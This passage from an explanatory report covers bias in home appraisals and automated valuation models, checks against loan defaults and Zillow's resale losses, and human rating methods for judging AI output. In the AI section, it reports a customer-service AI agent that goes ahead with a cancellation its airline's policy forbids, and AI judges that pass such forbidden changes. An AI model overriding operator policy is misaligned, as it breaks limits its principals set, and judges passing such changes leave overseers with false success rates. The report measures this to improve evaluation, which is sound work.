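A premium of this size is plausible given what Bayer and colleagues found, although not everyone who buys in a majority-Black neighbourhood is Black. The 13% estimate has the same problem. Grodzicki and colleagues used each neighbourhood's Black population in 1970 to predict its Black population today, which should remove the influence of recent local changes. But if buyers overpay more in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, they would still attribute the resulting low appraisals to the appraisers.

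Grodzicki and colleagues also found that the difference largely disappeared when the appraiser had worked in the neighbourhood before, or when other appraisers had recently valued many homes there. This is harder to explain by overpayment, because buyers presumably overpay by the same amount whichever appraiser the lender hires. The researchers suggest that appraisers who know little about an area rely on its racial makeup as a guide to value. One version of the paper links this to "information based models of discrimination", while the other refers only to an information-based mechanism.

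Appraisers may also keep getting work in an area because they rarely report low values there, since they lose orders when their appraisals are low. Grodzicki and colleagues control for each appraiser's general tendencies, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Jackson's results also depend on which homes the study compares. Black and Hispanic borrowers were more likely than white borrowers to receive a low appraisal within the same metropolitan area or county, but less likely within the same census tract, a small area that researchers often treat as a neighbourhood. Jackson suggests that minority borrowers tend to buy in tracts where low appraisals are common.

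Suppose 14% of appraisals are low in one neighbourhood and 8% in another, regardless of the buyer's race. If 80% of Black buyers and 20% of white buyers choose the first, the overall rates are 12.8% for Black buyers and 9.2% for white buyers, although there is no gap within either neighbourhood. Comparing buyers within a neighbourhood removes the effect of legitimate differences between areas, but it also hides any bias against a whole area. A validator should therefore report both the overall and the within-neighbourhood comparisons.

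Williamson and Palim's results depend on which AVM is used. In majority-Black neighbourhoods, the median appraisal was 1.84% above the first AVM's estimate for white owners and 0.25% below it for Black owners, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The gap was 1.3 points with the second AVM. In majority-white neighbourhoods, both AVMs gave a gap of about 1 point.

Williamson and Palim also counted appraisals at least 10% above or below the first AVM's estimate. In majority-Black neighbourhoods, 23% of white owners' appraisals were at least 10% above it, compared with 13% of Black owners'. The share at least 10% below it was similar for both groups. When Fannie Mae looked into more recent overvaluations, the most common specific reason white owners' homes in these neighbourhoods were overvalued was that the appraiser had used comparable sales from outside the area. Williamson and Palim caution that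 gentrification could also explain some of the difference.

Fannie Mae built both AVMs from its database of more than 54 million appraisals. Williamson and Palim describe the models as independent of each other because they use different methods and inputs, but both may reproduce the appraisers' bias from that database, which would make the measured gap too small.

Bosshardt and colleagues avoid relying on prices and AVMs, which may be biased, but they have to assume that similar homes in the same tract are equally valuable. The gap was 5.1% when they controlled only for the homes' characteristics and the date. It fell to 2.4%, or about $11,200 on an average home, when they also compared homes within the same tract and quarter. Appraisers rated single women's homes lower for condition and construction quality and recorded fewer updates to them. Those ratings may be accurate, in which case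 part of the 2.4% is a real difference in value. If the ratings are biased, controlling for them would hide part of the bias.

Using later sale prices as the reference could make this gap disappear, because Goldsmith-Pinkham and Shue found that single women also sell their homes for 2% to 3% less than single men. But market value doesn't depend on how well a particular seller bargains, so an accurate appraisal of a home would be the same whether a single woman or a single man owned it.

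The appraiser's sex seems to matter little. In Bosshardt and colleagues' data, the gap was about 4% (0.1 percentage points) smaller with a female appraiser. Conklin, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Appraisal and Gender*, studied mortgages from 2000 to 2007 and mostly found no significant differences between male and female appraisers.

### Larger errors and errors in one direction

Even if an AVM doesn't use the owner's race, it can still be less accurate in some neighbourhoods. The Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, found larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods, whereas Veros, a company that sells AVMs, reported no difference. Jackson cites research like the Urban Institute's as a reason to doubt that AVMs are race-blind. The Urban Institute and Veros findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model can make larger errors in one neighbourhood without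 undervaluing the homes there on average.

Percentage errors can be larger just because the homes are cheaper. Suppose a model's estimate is off by $15,000 because no database records that the roof is worn out. That is 13% of the price of a home that sells for $115,000, but only 3.6% for one that sells for $415,000. If homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods cost less on average, percentage errors there will tend to be larger even if race has no other influence on the model.

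The validator can check for this denominator effect by comparing neighbourhoods using only homes of similar value. Grouping the homes by sale price would distort the comparison, since a home that sold unusually cheaply would end up in too low a group. Grouping them by last year's tax value is better because that value doesn't depend on the sale.

The denominator effect doesn't make the errors harmless. If the model's estimate is $15,000 too low and the lender will lend 80% of that estimate, the buyer has to find another $12,000. This raises a 20% down payment by 52% on the cheaper home, from $23,000 to $35,000, but by only 14% on the more expensive one.

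The size and direction of errors need separate measures. In this example, the model is less accurate in the first neighbourhood but undervalues homes on average only in the second:

| Errors on four homes | Average error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| −13%, −11%, +11%, +13% | 0% | 12% |
| −6%, −5%, −5%, −4% | −5% | 5% |

Noise in the reference can also create a false difference between groups in average signed error when the validator divides by the reference. Suppose a model's valuation M matches market value exactly and prices P are right on average, but the noise in prices is 10% in one neighbourhood and 15% in another. The average of (M − P) / P is then about +1% in the first and +2.4% in the second, because a price that is too low raises the percentage error by more than a price that is too high by the same amount lowers it. The median avoids this problem if prices are too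 high as often as they are too low.

The choice of formula greatly affects the racial gap in the New Century data. The average ratio of appraisal to AVM estimate was 1.12 for Black owners and 1.09 for white owners, a gap of 3 points. But dividing the average appraisal by the average AVM estimate gives 1.036 and 1.032, a gap of 0.4 points. Very low AVM estimates on some cheap homes may explain much of the difference between the two results. These figures don't control for ZIP code, so they can't replace the 0.9-point estimate, but they show that a gap of that size may depend on how the researchers average the data.

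### Reporting a group gap

A validator can test for group gaps in four steps:

1. Decide whose group matters. For a refinancing it is usually the owner's. For a purchase it could be the buyer's, the seller's or the neighbourhood's.
2. Report the median error and the typical size of error for each group against every available reference. Include comparisons both across the whole area and within neighbourhoods.
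3. Calculate how much the reference's own error would have to differ between the groups to remove or reverse the gap.
4. Look for a comparison in which the reference's bias cancels, such as the same appraiser in familiar and unfamiliar neighbourhoods.

For the third step, let R be the reference:

gap in M/V = gap in M/R + gap in R/V

The gap in M/V is zero when the reference has a gap of the same size as the measured one but with the opposite sign. Suppose a lender tests its AVM in majority-Black neighbourhoods and compares the results with other neighbourhoods:

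| Reference | Gap in average error | Gap in size of error | What would remove the gap in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | −3.0 points | +4 points | Buyers in majority-Black neighbourhoods pay 3% more, relative to market value, than buyers elsewhere |
| Blind appraisal | −1.5 points | +3 points | Appraisals in majority-Black neighbourhoods are 1.5% higher, relative to market value, than elsewhere |

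If buyers in majority-Black neighbourhoods pay a 2% premium, the first result shrinks to −1.0. The second result would disappear only if appraisers favoured these neighbourhoods, but the purchase studies suggest that they may appraise homes there too low. If those appraisals are 1% too low, the gap grows to −2.5. The model therefore probably undervalues these homes by about 1 to 2.5 points relative to homes elsewhere. If the target is the price without discrimination, the lender also has to allow for any discount that buyers apply to the neighbourhood.

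The comparison needs a reasonably large sample. If the model typically misses by 8%, prices have 10% noise, and the errors are unrelated, 1,000 sales in each group give a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points for the gap between the groups.

The validator can lower one group's contract prices by 1%, then 2%, and so on, recounting the low appraisals each time until the groups' rates match. This is approximate, since appraisers lean towards the contract price and might have reported different values if it had been lower.

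### Changing what the appraiser knows

A stronger test varies what the appraiser knows about the owner while keeping the homes comparable. Bosshardt and colleagues approximated this by looking at owners whose first names did not indicate their sex but whose loan records did. Among these owners, single women's homes were appraised only 1.1% lower than single men's, about half the usual gap. This suggests that appraisers gave lower values partly because they could tell the owner was a woman. But many of the unclear names were simply missing from the databases the researchers used, and those owners may differ from others in ways that affect the comparison.

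The gap was also smaller for hybrid appraisals, in which someone else inspects the home and the appraiser never meets the owner. That result is weaker because the researchers had no data on the homes' characteristics for this part of the study.

NCRC's *Faulty Foundations* describes seven tests in which two randomly chosen appraisers each valued the same home. NCRC recruited Baltimore-area couples with one Black and one white partner. Only the Black partner was home for one appraiser's visit, and only the white partner was home for the other's. The testers also changed the decor to match, removing every sign of a Black resident before the white partner met the appraiser.

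Because both appraisers value the same home, market value cancels:

log A₁ − log A₂ = effect of the owner's apparent race + difference between the appraisers' other errors

The experiment therefore needs no outside reference, but seven tests are too few to measure a small effect. If appraisals are as noisy as in the foreclosure study, the difference between two appraisals of the same home has a standard deviation of about 17%, and the average over seven homes has a standard error of about 6.4 points. The experiment would need about 90 homes for a true effect of 3.6 points to be twice its standard error, and about 1,400 homes for a true effect of 0.9 points.

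A large lender could run a similar experiment during its normal business by randomly assigning refinancings to traditional or hybrid appraisals. For each method, it would calculate the gap between single women and single men in the ratio of the appraisal to an AVM estimate stored beforehand. Any AVM bias against one group would distort both gaps equally, so the difference between the gaps would still show the effect of meeting the owner. If the ratio had a 15% spread, the lender would need about 14,400 refinancings, split equally among the four combinations of owner and method, to estimate that difference with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The appraisal form would also have to omit the owner's first name, or the hybrid appraiser could still infer the owner's sex.

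## Checking valuations against loan defaults and trading losses

A validator can also wait and check whether a valuation predicted a later financial loss, such as a borrower's default for a lender or a loss on resale for a company that buys homes to resell. These outcomes don't reveal market value, but they are hard to match by copying. An appraiser can match the contract price perfectly by repeating it, but that doesn't make the borrower any more likely to repay.

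### Why an inflated valuation should predict default

Lenders judge the risk of a loan partly by its loan-to-value ratio, the loan divided by the home's value. Suppose an owner borrows $320,000 against a house valued at $400,000, a ratio of 80%. If the house is worth only $360,000, the true ratio is 89%. Suppose prices then fall by 15%. With an accurate valuation, the owner could still have sold the house for $340,000 and repaid the loan. Instead it sells for $306,000, which leaves $14,000 of the loan unpaid, so the owner is more likely to default after losing a job.

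A lender with an appraisal A and an AVM estimate M for each home can test them together. Let L be the loan:

log odds of default = a + β log(L/A) + γ log(A/M) + borrower's credit score, income and so on

If the appraisals were exactly right, the AVM would add no information and γ would be zero. If both have errors and these are unrelated, γ/β is roughly the AVM's weight in the most accurate weighted average of the two. With typical errors of 6% for appraisals and 8% for the AVM, that weight is 36%.

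### Evidence that overvalued homes lead to more defaults

Carrillo, Doerner and Larson (2018), in *House Price Markups and Mortgage Defaults*, predicted each home's price from its previous sale and the change in a local price index, then followed 3.4 million purchase loans. In the 2021 revision, buyers who paid 20% more than the predicted price were about 50% more likely to default than those who paid 20% less, even with the same loan-to-value ratio. When a borrower defaulted, having paid 20% above the prediction was associated with an extra 3.5% in credit losses, compared with having paid the predicted price. Wu and Rosenblatt (2018), in *What Happens After You Overpay for a House*, similarly found that serious default rose steadily with overpayment, measured against several model valuations.

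Carrillo and colleagues don't claim that overpaying causes default. People who have less to lose from defaulting may also be willing to bid more.

Inflated appraisals show a similar pattern. *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market* (Kruger and Maturana, 2021) found that appraisals averaged 5% above AVM estimates, and that high appraisals predicted missed payments and losses on the securities built from the loans. Lenders charged higher interest on these loans, but the prices of the securities hardly reflected the risk. Agarwal and colleagues found that refinancing loans with inflated valuations defaulted more often, and that lenders' pricing offset 60% to 90% of the bias. Higher interest raises monthly payments, which may have caused some of the defaults.

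Many loans from before the 2008 crisis also had overstated incomes or undisclosed second mortgages, so it is hard to tell how much of the default risk came from the appraisals.

### Misreported home attributes

In *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias*, Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu studied loans from 2013 to 2017, after lenders had tightened their checks on borrowers. They used 28 million descriptions of homes from appraisals for 4.6 million loan applications. An appraiser who uses a past sale as a comparable has to describe that home as it was when it sold. If the same appraiser uses the same sale in two reports, the descriptions should match, even if the owner has since changed the home.

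In *Attribute (Mis)Reporting and Appraisal Bias*, an earlier draft by Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu, the median adjustment for size was $231 per square foot. An appraiser who describes a 2,000-square-foot comparable as 1,950 square feet could therefore add $11,550 to its adjusted price.

The draft covers about 3.4 million comparables that the same appraiser used at least twice. For 75.1% of them, all seven recorded attributes matched every time. When the contract price of the home being appraised was above an AVM estimate, appraisers reported the same comparable as 4 square feet smaller on average, with a condition score 0.9% lower. These average differences are small because most descriptions didn't change. Random typing errors in a comparable's description wouldn't depend on another home's contract price, so this is good evidence that some appraisers distorted the facts on purpose. Part of the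 pattern could also come from honest appraisers who recheck comparables only when the price looks high.

In the published study, highly leveraged borrowers whose appraisals had inconsistent attributes were 9.8% more likely, in relative terms, to become seriously delinquent. In the draft, about 1.6% of loans above 90% of the home's value became seriously delinquent when the appraiser hadn't understated a comparable. A 9.8% increase on that rate would mean about 16 more delinquencies per 10,000 loans.

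Of the 962,374 loans in the draft, 1.01% were at least 60 days behind by the end of 2018. Understated comparables made no difference to delinquency on average or for loans between 80% and 90% of the home's value. For loans above 90%, delinquency was 5.0% higher when comparables were understated, or 5.9% higher after controlling for the lender. A small overvaluation plausibly matters most to borrowers with little equity. But the draft's equation doesn't include credit score or income, so misreporting may partly be a sign that someone was determined to close a weak loan.

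A lender can run the consistency check on its own files without waiting for loans to default. In the published study, 31.2% of appraisers who reused comparables significantly understated at least one attribute in more than 10% of their appraisals.

### Do AVMs or appraisals predict default better?

For purchase loans, the AVM predicted default better than the appraisal did. *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* uses about 900,000 loans from 2003 to 2009 and counts a loan as defaulted if the borrower fell at least 120 days behind within three years. An AVM estimate that was low relative to the sale price predicted default in every group of loans. The appraisal helped predict default only when it was above the price. Loans with an appraisal exactly equal to the price had a default rate 0.73 to 0.78 percentage points higher than other loans, a large difference given the overall rate of 4.5%.

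For refinancing, appraisals and AVM estimates were almost equally useful for predicting default. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little (2017), in *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages*, had 9 million appraisals from 2013 to 2017 and followed the completed loans for two years. They built one default risk model with appraisals and another with AVM estimates. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the appraisal model gave the defaulter the higher risk about 84.1% of the time and the AVM model 83.8%, if ties are ignored. They conclude that bias in the appraisals and noise in the AVM roughly cancelled out.

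The purchase result is plausible because those appraisers knew the contract price. But the two studies also cover different periods, and the earlier one includes the housing crash.

The near tie in refinancing may also be weak evidence about the quality of either valuation. Both risk models included credit score, debt and loan size, which may account for most of their accuracy. Running the same model without a valuation would show how much each valuation improves the predictions.

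Ranking borrowers also can't reveal an error that affects every home by the same percentage. If an AVM values every home 10% too high, every loan-to-value ratio falls by the same proportion, so the order of the loans doesn't change.

### Zillow's home-buying losses

A company that trades on its valuations learns much faster that it is overvaluing homes in general. Zillow Offers bought homes directly from owners, repaired them and resold them. In 2021 the segment that contained this business lost $881.5 million before tax and sold 15,436 homes, according to Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*. Its costs included $407.9 million in write-downs on homes it had bought for more than it later expected to recover. The segment's loss was about $57,000 per home sold, but that includes staff, interest and the cost of closing the business. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business*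 (2022) puts the average loss at about $25,000 per home before interest.

Zillow Group (2021) announced the closure in November, saying that home prices were far less predictable than it had expected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that the company had earlier blamed a labour shortage. According to the shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, the business needed accurate forecasts three to six months ahead and aimed to keep its profit or loss per home within 2%. RealTrends (2021) reports that the result instead worsened by about 12 percentage points in two quarters, to an expected loss of 5% to 7%.

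The mistake was expensive because Zillow was buying homes so fast. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). At about $400,000 each, overpaying by 5% for the homes it bought would cost about $194 million. An error in forecasting the whole market shifts every valuation in the same direction, so buying more homes doesn't average it out.

Zillow Group also misjudged its own losses. In November it forecast another $240 million to $265 million in losses on top of a $304 million write-down, but it later reported that its fourth-quarter inventory losses were smaller than expected.

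In the same annual report, Zillow reported that the Zestimate's median error was 2.65% for listed homes and 7.26% for unlisted ones. Those figures don't measure the accuracy of offers made months before a resale, and they include homes whose owners would never have sold to Zillow.

### When sellers choose which offers to accept

Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. The company therefore buys too many of the homes it overvalued, even if its valuations are right on average. This differs from the selection of homes into sale because the model's error affects which homes the company buys.

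Suppose 300 owners each have a home worth $400,000. The company offers its estimate and charges a fee that leaves $8,000 of profit when the estimate is right.

| Offer | Owners who get it | Owners who accept | Profit per home | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $380,000 | 100 | 10 | $28,000 | $280,000 |
| $400,000 | 100 | 30 | $8,000 | $240,000 |
| $420,000 | 100 | 60 | −$12,000 | −$720,000 |

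The average error across all 300 offers is zero, but the company loses $200,000 on the 100 homes it buys. In general, if e is the error in an offer and p the chance that the owner accepts it,

average error on homes bought = average e + Cov(e, p) / average p

In the example this is 0 + 0.83% / 0.333 = 2.5%, or $10,000 per home, which is more than the planned profit.

The company could lower every offer by $10,000. If 5, 20 and 45 owners then accept, it makes about $6,600 per home but buys only 70 homes. If its errors were larger, it would have to cut its offers further and lose more business.

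*Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) found that companies like Zillow Offers earned a spread of about 5% and operated mainly where homes sold easily and AVMs had small errors. In the paper's economic model, quick offers miss details that owners know about. According to Columbia Business School's summary, a valuation error of just over 5% can attract enough owners of overpriced homes to make such a company's market share collapse.

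This could explain part of Zillow's loss, but the total doesn't show how much came from sellers' choices and how much from a bad market forecast. A company could separate the two by recording every offer and tracking what the homes later sell for, including those whose owners refused. If the homes it bought and the homes it didn't both sell for 5% less than forecast, the forecast was wrong for the whole market. If only the homes it bought fall short, sellers' choices are the more likely cause.

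### Limits of using defaults

A refused loan leaves no default record. Suppose 1,000 buyers apply for loans and the appraiser gives low values to 100 of the homes, which stops those sales. Of these 100 buyers, 20 would have defaulted, compared with 9 of the other 900. The lender's records contain only the 9 defaults, so they don't show that the low valuations prevented 20 more.

This also biases a comparison towards the AVM. Low appraisals stop some of the riskiest loans, so appraisals look less informative than they were when they are judged only on the loans that were made. If the lender didn't act on the AVM estimates, low estimates didn't remove loans from the data in this way. *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* acknowledges that its data can't show how much appraisals helped to prevent defaults.

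Defaults also depend on borrowers' incomes and later house prices. In a rising market, an owner who can't pay can usually sell, even if the original valuation was 10% too high. Few defaults then occur, so the test needs a large sample. If 1% of loans normally default and overvaluation raises that to 1.1%, the lender needs about 80,000 loans in each group for the difference to be twice its standard error. Even with 9 million appraisals, Krivorotov and Lacour-Little saw only about 130 foreclosures within two years, too few to compare losses in detail.

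Outcomes can take years to appear, as they can for AI advice, and by then the developer may have replaced the version of the AVM that made the estimates.

The most serious limit of checking valuations against defaults is that undervaluation makes a lender's record look better. If an AVM values a $400,000 home at $360,000, an 80% loan is $288,000 instead of $320,000. The owner gets $32,000 less, but the loan is safer for the lender because it is only 72% of the home's true value. An AVM that undervalued only Black owners' homes would harm those owners and might reduce defaults.

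Lenders value a home at the lower of its price and its appraisal. *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* shows that this figure is too low on average even when the price and the appraisal are each unbiased, by about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the difference between them. If that standard deviation is 10%, the lender's figure is about 4% below market value on average. A low default rate may therefore result from this practice and not from the quality of the appraisals.

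### Which targets this check can validate

| Target | What later outcomes can test |
|---|---|
| Resale price in a few months | The forecast itself, if the company also follows refused offers |
| Lender's proceeds from a quick sale | The estimate itself, but only for homes the lender repossesses |
| Long-term value | Whether high valuations led to losses when a boom ended |
| Market value | Whether the model overvalues some homes relative to others, but not its average error |
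| Fair tax base | Nothing directly, because neither outcome measures how fairly owners share the bill |
| Price without discrimination | Nothing directly, because borrowers and resellers face actual market prices |

A large number of loans can make the evidence for a model's estimates of long-term value look stronger than it is. A crash may affect millions of borrowers, but it is one event, and a model that would have limited losses in 2008 may not do so in the next crash.

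## Building a human reference for judging AI output

Defaults and resale losses come late, but they give a lender something to check a valuation against. Many AI tasks have no such outcome. If someone who has just lost a job asks a chatbot what to do first, nobody will ever see what would have happened with different advice. Developers therefore use raters' labels as the reference. A validator can check those labels much as they would check a set of appraisals. The main difference is that two raters sometimes disagree without either being wrong, because they value different things.

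### What corresponds to the appraiser and the price

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a simulated customer who asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy forbids the cancellation, but the agent politely goes ahead. An AI judge, a language model that grades other models' output, passes the conversation. The conversation fails under the benchmark's answer key because the airline's database ended up in the wrong state.

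| Home valuation | Grading the airline's agent |
|---|---|
| Appraiser | Rater who reads the conversation |
| AVM | AI judge |
| Contract price that the appraiser knows | Any verdict the rater sees first, or the name of the model |
| Market value | A defined quality, such as whether the agent followed the policy |
| Sale price | Often nothing |

The last row matters because a buyer who overpays loses money, whereas a rater who picks the wrong label usually loses nothing. The comparison also fails because the targets differ. Market value is a single figure, so two appraisers who give different figures can't both be exactly right. But two raters who disagree about whether some advice was too blunt may both be right about what they would want to hear.

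### Later events as a reference

Research proposals have the closest equivalent to a home's sale price, because other researchers later publish papers on the same subjects. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had AI systems write astronomy questions from papers published up to 2020, then checked them against later papers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals fell well short of the human papers, and experts who didn't know which were which also rated them lower, especially on expected success.

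Later papers are a flawed reference, much like sale prices. Researchers may ignore a good question because a telescope is delayed, or pursue a poor one because the topic is fashionable. The ranking of two sets of questions can also reverse depending on whether we count the questions that later papers took up or the ones they answered. In Mao's study, later papers took up 96% of the questions that a language model wrote without further guidance but answered only 15% of them. For questions built from conflicts between published findings, the figures were 74% and 39%.

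Other researchers use judgments that institutions have already recorded. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels 1,099 machine learning proposals with conference reviewers' soundness scores. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses journals' publication decisions in management research. Eleven leading models barely beat chance at predicting the quality tier of a research pitch. Models trained on past decisions did better, though that training could also teach them the editors' prejudices.

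Even with later papers as evidence, someone has to decide whether a paper really answers a question, so the validator still needs raters.

### Collecting the ratings

1. Define each quality separately, and write down how to label the difficult cases.
2. Draw a sample that includes every kind of output, and record how common each kind is in normal use.
3. Hide the AI judge's verdicts, the name of the model and any answer key.
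4. Have at least two raters, and preferably three, label every item without talking to each other.
5. Save these original labels before anyone discusses them.
6. Measure how well the raters agree. If agreement is poor, fix the definitions and collect new labels before scoring any model.

Im used three separate yes-or-no labels: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change or not change the database. An agent that confirms a permitted request but applies it to the wrong item gets "no" for handling, "yes" for policy and "no" for the database. With a single "success" label, each rater would have to decide which of the three matters most.

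Advice needs more careful definitions. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) wrote 230 scenarios and scored 4,134 replies from 18 models without knowing which model wrote each reply. They gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 3 for advancing the person's stated goal, acknowledging obstacles such as a missed deadline, and replacing help with reassurance. For the last score, the rater mentally deletes every purely supportive sentence and checks whether a complete answer remains. Ariel and Laban acknowledge that some users might prefer a gentler answer than one judged against their stated goal. Judging by the stated goal is a choice of target, like a lender's choice between market value and the proceeds of a quick sale.

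The sample should include items that the AI judge did not flag. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends this because a validator who reviews only flagged items never sees what the judge missed. The sample should also resemble real use. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,707 consumer health questions from six benchmarks. Only 5.5% concerned managing a chronic disease, although chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. Reweighting can correct for that imbalance, but not for cases that are nearly absent. Only 73 questions mentioned suicidal thoughts, and 9 of those came from the newest group of benchmarks, which includes simulated conversations with a chatbot.

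Im's raters saw the policy, the conversation and the agent's actions, but not the model's name, the automated verdicts or the answer key. They disagreed on 80 of 360 labels and settled those in a meeting. Im had kept the original labels, so the analysis could be repeated using only those on which the raters had agreed from the start. The main results held, except that the ranking of evaluators on policy compliance changed. This check is useful, but it leaves out the hardest cases. The two raters were Im and a colleague from the same company, so they may have shared assumptions that outsiders would question.

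### Cohen's kappa

Raters agree on some labels by luck. If two raters each label 75% of conversations "compliant" at random, they will agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If these two raters agreed 74% of the time, their kappa would be (0.74 − 0.625) / 0.375 = 0.31.

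Im's two raters first agreed on 65.0% of the policy compliance labels, with a kappa of 0.32. After meeting to clarify the definition, they relabelled everything and agreed on 74.2%, but kappa slipped to 0.31. Both raters were now choosing "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. A validator should therefore report the raw agreement and the share of each label along with kappa.

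The appraisers in the foreclosure study did even worse, with a kappa of about 0.17 for their condition grades and 0.11 for construction quality.

A high kappa doesn't mean the labels are correct. Raters who always chose the longer of two answers would agree perfectly, even if length had nothing to do with quality.

### When models agree more than people do

Mao, who is not an astronomer, labeled 90 questions as answered, partly addressed, raised but still open, or not addressed by later papers. A professional annotation team and five AI models labeled the same questions. Ariel and Laban recruited two outside raters for 191 of their replies and compared the ratings with those of two AI judges. The table shows kappa for each study, but the two rows are not strictly comparable because Ariel and Laban's version gives partial credit for near misses.

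| Study | Two people | Two AI models | People and AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao, what became of a question | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 to 0.26 (professional team only) |
| Ariel and Laban, reassurance in place of help | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The 0.60 is for two leading models from different companies, which gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions. A developer who checked only whether the models agreed would have thought the labels fairly reliable. Mao blames the definitions rather than the judges, because even with written instructions and examples, the two people could not apply the definitions consistently. Two astronomers might have agreed more often, so the 0.17 is weak evidence about expert agreement.

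Ariel and Laban's raters agreed well, perhaps because the deletion test gave them something concrete to do. The outside raters' scores also closely matched the authors' (0.82), so people who had not designed the test could apply it. This makes it harder to excuse the AI judges' scores, which were noticeably different from the human ones.

Mao also checked whether the main AI judge's verdicts depended on the evidence by pairing each question with papers found for a different one. With the original papers, the judge had classified 74% of the questions as ones that later papers engaged with. With the wrong papers, this fell to 20%, when it should have been close to zero. A validator can run the same check on human raters by adding a few mismatched items to their work.

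### Testing AI judges against the labels

Im ran AI agents through 2,160 simulated conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, and had the two raters label 120 of them. An AI judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's answer key only 56.2% of the time, so its consistency did not show that it was accurate.

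The table compares several evaluators with the human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations. The "simple rule" checks only whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change. The last column covers 11 conversations in which the raters confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change.

| Evaluator | Agreement with raters on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Forbidden changes passed |
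|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 81.8% | 0 of 11 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.4% | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0 of 11 |
| Passing everything | 56.8% | 11 of 11 |

GPT-4.1 mini was hardly better than passing every conversation. It passed about 92% of the conversations that the raters failed and failed about 3% of those they passed. A company that relied on it would have reported a success rate of about 95%, compared with 57% according to the raters. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy made it catch every forbidden change, but it then also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the raters considered fully correct.

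Labelling every conversation "compliant" matched the raters' judgments of policy compliance 68.8% of the time, and no evaluator did better. The raters disagreed most on this quality, so problems with the labels may partly explain the poor results. Im therefore doesn't rank the evaluators on policy compliance.

### Errors in the answer key

Answer keys can be wrong far more often than their users expect. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) presents a test of 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients. Software wrote most of the reference answers, and a physician corrected 54 of them. Stinard, an emergency physician, later audited 120 questions and found that 56% of their reference answers were defective. Two outside physicians reviewed a smaller set and put the rate at 61% to 64%.

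Many of the defects arose because the software treated "history of heart failure" as meaning that the condition was over, whereas doctors normally use the phrase for a chronic condition. Any AI system that relied on the same software would repeat the mistake and match the key. In the audit, the AI answers were right 59% of the time when the key was wrong, compared with 46% when the key was right, so the faulty key probably made the AI look worse than it was.

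Physicians' standards varied too. The two senior physicians accepted 39 to 46 of 100 AI answers, and the trainee accepted 65. Stinard's system gave the AI better-organised records, which raised the share of correct answers by 30 and 36 percentage points in the senior physicians' ratings but by only 2 points in the trainee's. With only one rater, the study could have found either a large gain or almost none.

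### Correcting for wrong labels

For yes-or-no labels, a validator can estimate how much errors in the reference affect a model's measured accuracy. Let a be the model's true accuracy and r the share of reference labels that are wrong. If the errors are independent, the model agrees with the reference when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

With a = 90% and r = 15%, agreement is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78%. A perfect model would agree only 85% of the time. Rearranging gives the true accuracy:

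a = (agreement − r) / (1 − 2r)

Here that is (0.78 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 90%. The result is sensitive to r:

| Assumed share of wrong labels | Estimated accuracy if agreement is 78% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 15% | 90% |
| 20% | 97% |

The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 400 items, the standard error is about 2 points for the agreement but 3 points for the corrected accuracy. If half the labels were wrong, every model would agree with them 50% of the time, however good it was, so no correction would be possible.

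We can estimate r from how often two raters agree when they work separately. If each is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the items. Im's raters agreed on 74.2% of the policy labels in the second round, so an error rate of 15% is realistic for a difficult quality. If the raters share some errors, they agree more often and this method underestimates r.

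Errors that the model shares with the reference distort the accuracy estimate more. Suppose the 90%-accurate model is wrong only where the reference is also wrong, perhaps because both favour confident answers. It then agrees with the reference on 85% + 10% = 95% of the items, ten points more than a perfect model would. The formula would put its accuracy at 114%. A validator would see that this is impossible, but a smaller overlap in errors would give a plausible number that is still too high. The risk is greatest for a model that learned from the same raters' labels or was trained to produce answers they rate highly.

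If raters make one kind of mistake more often than the other, the validator needs two error rates, one for good output and one for bad.

### The TASTE benchmark

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and four researchers from a pool of ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

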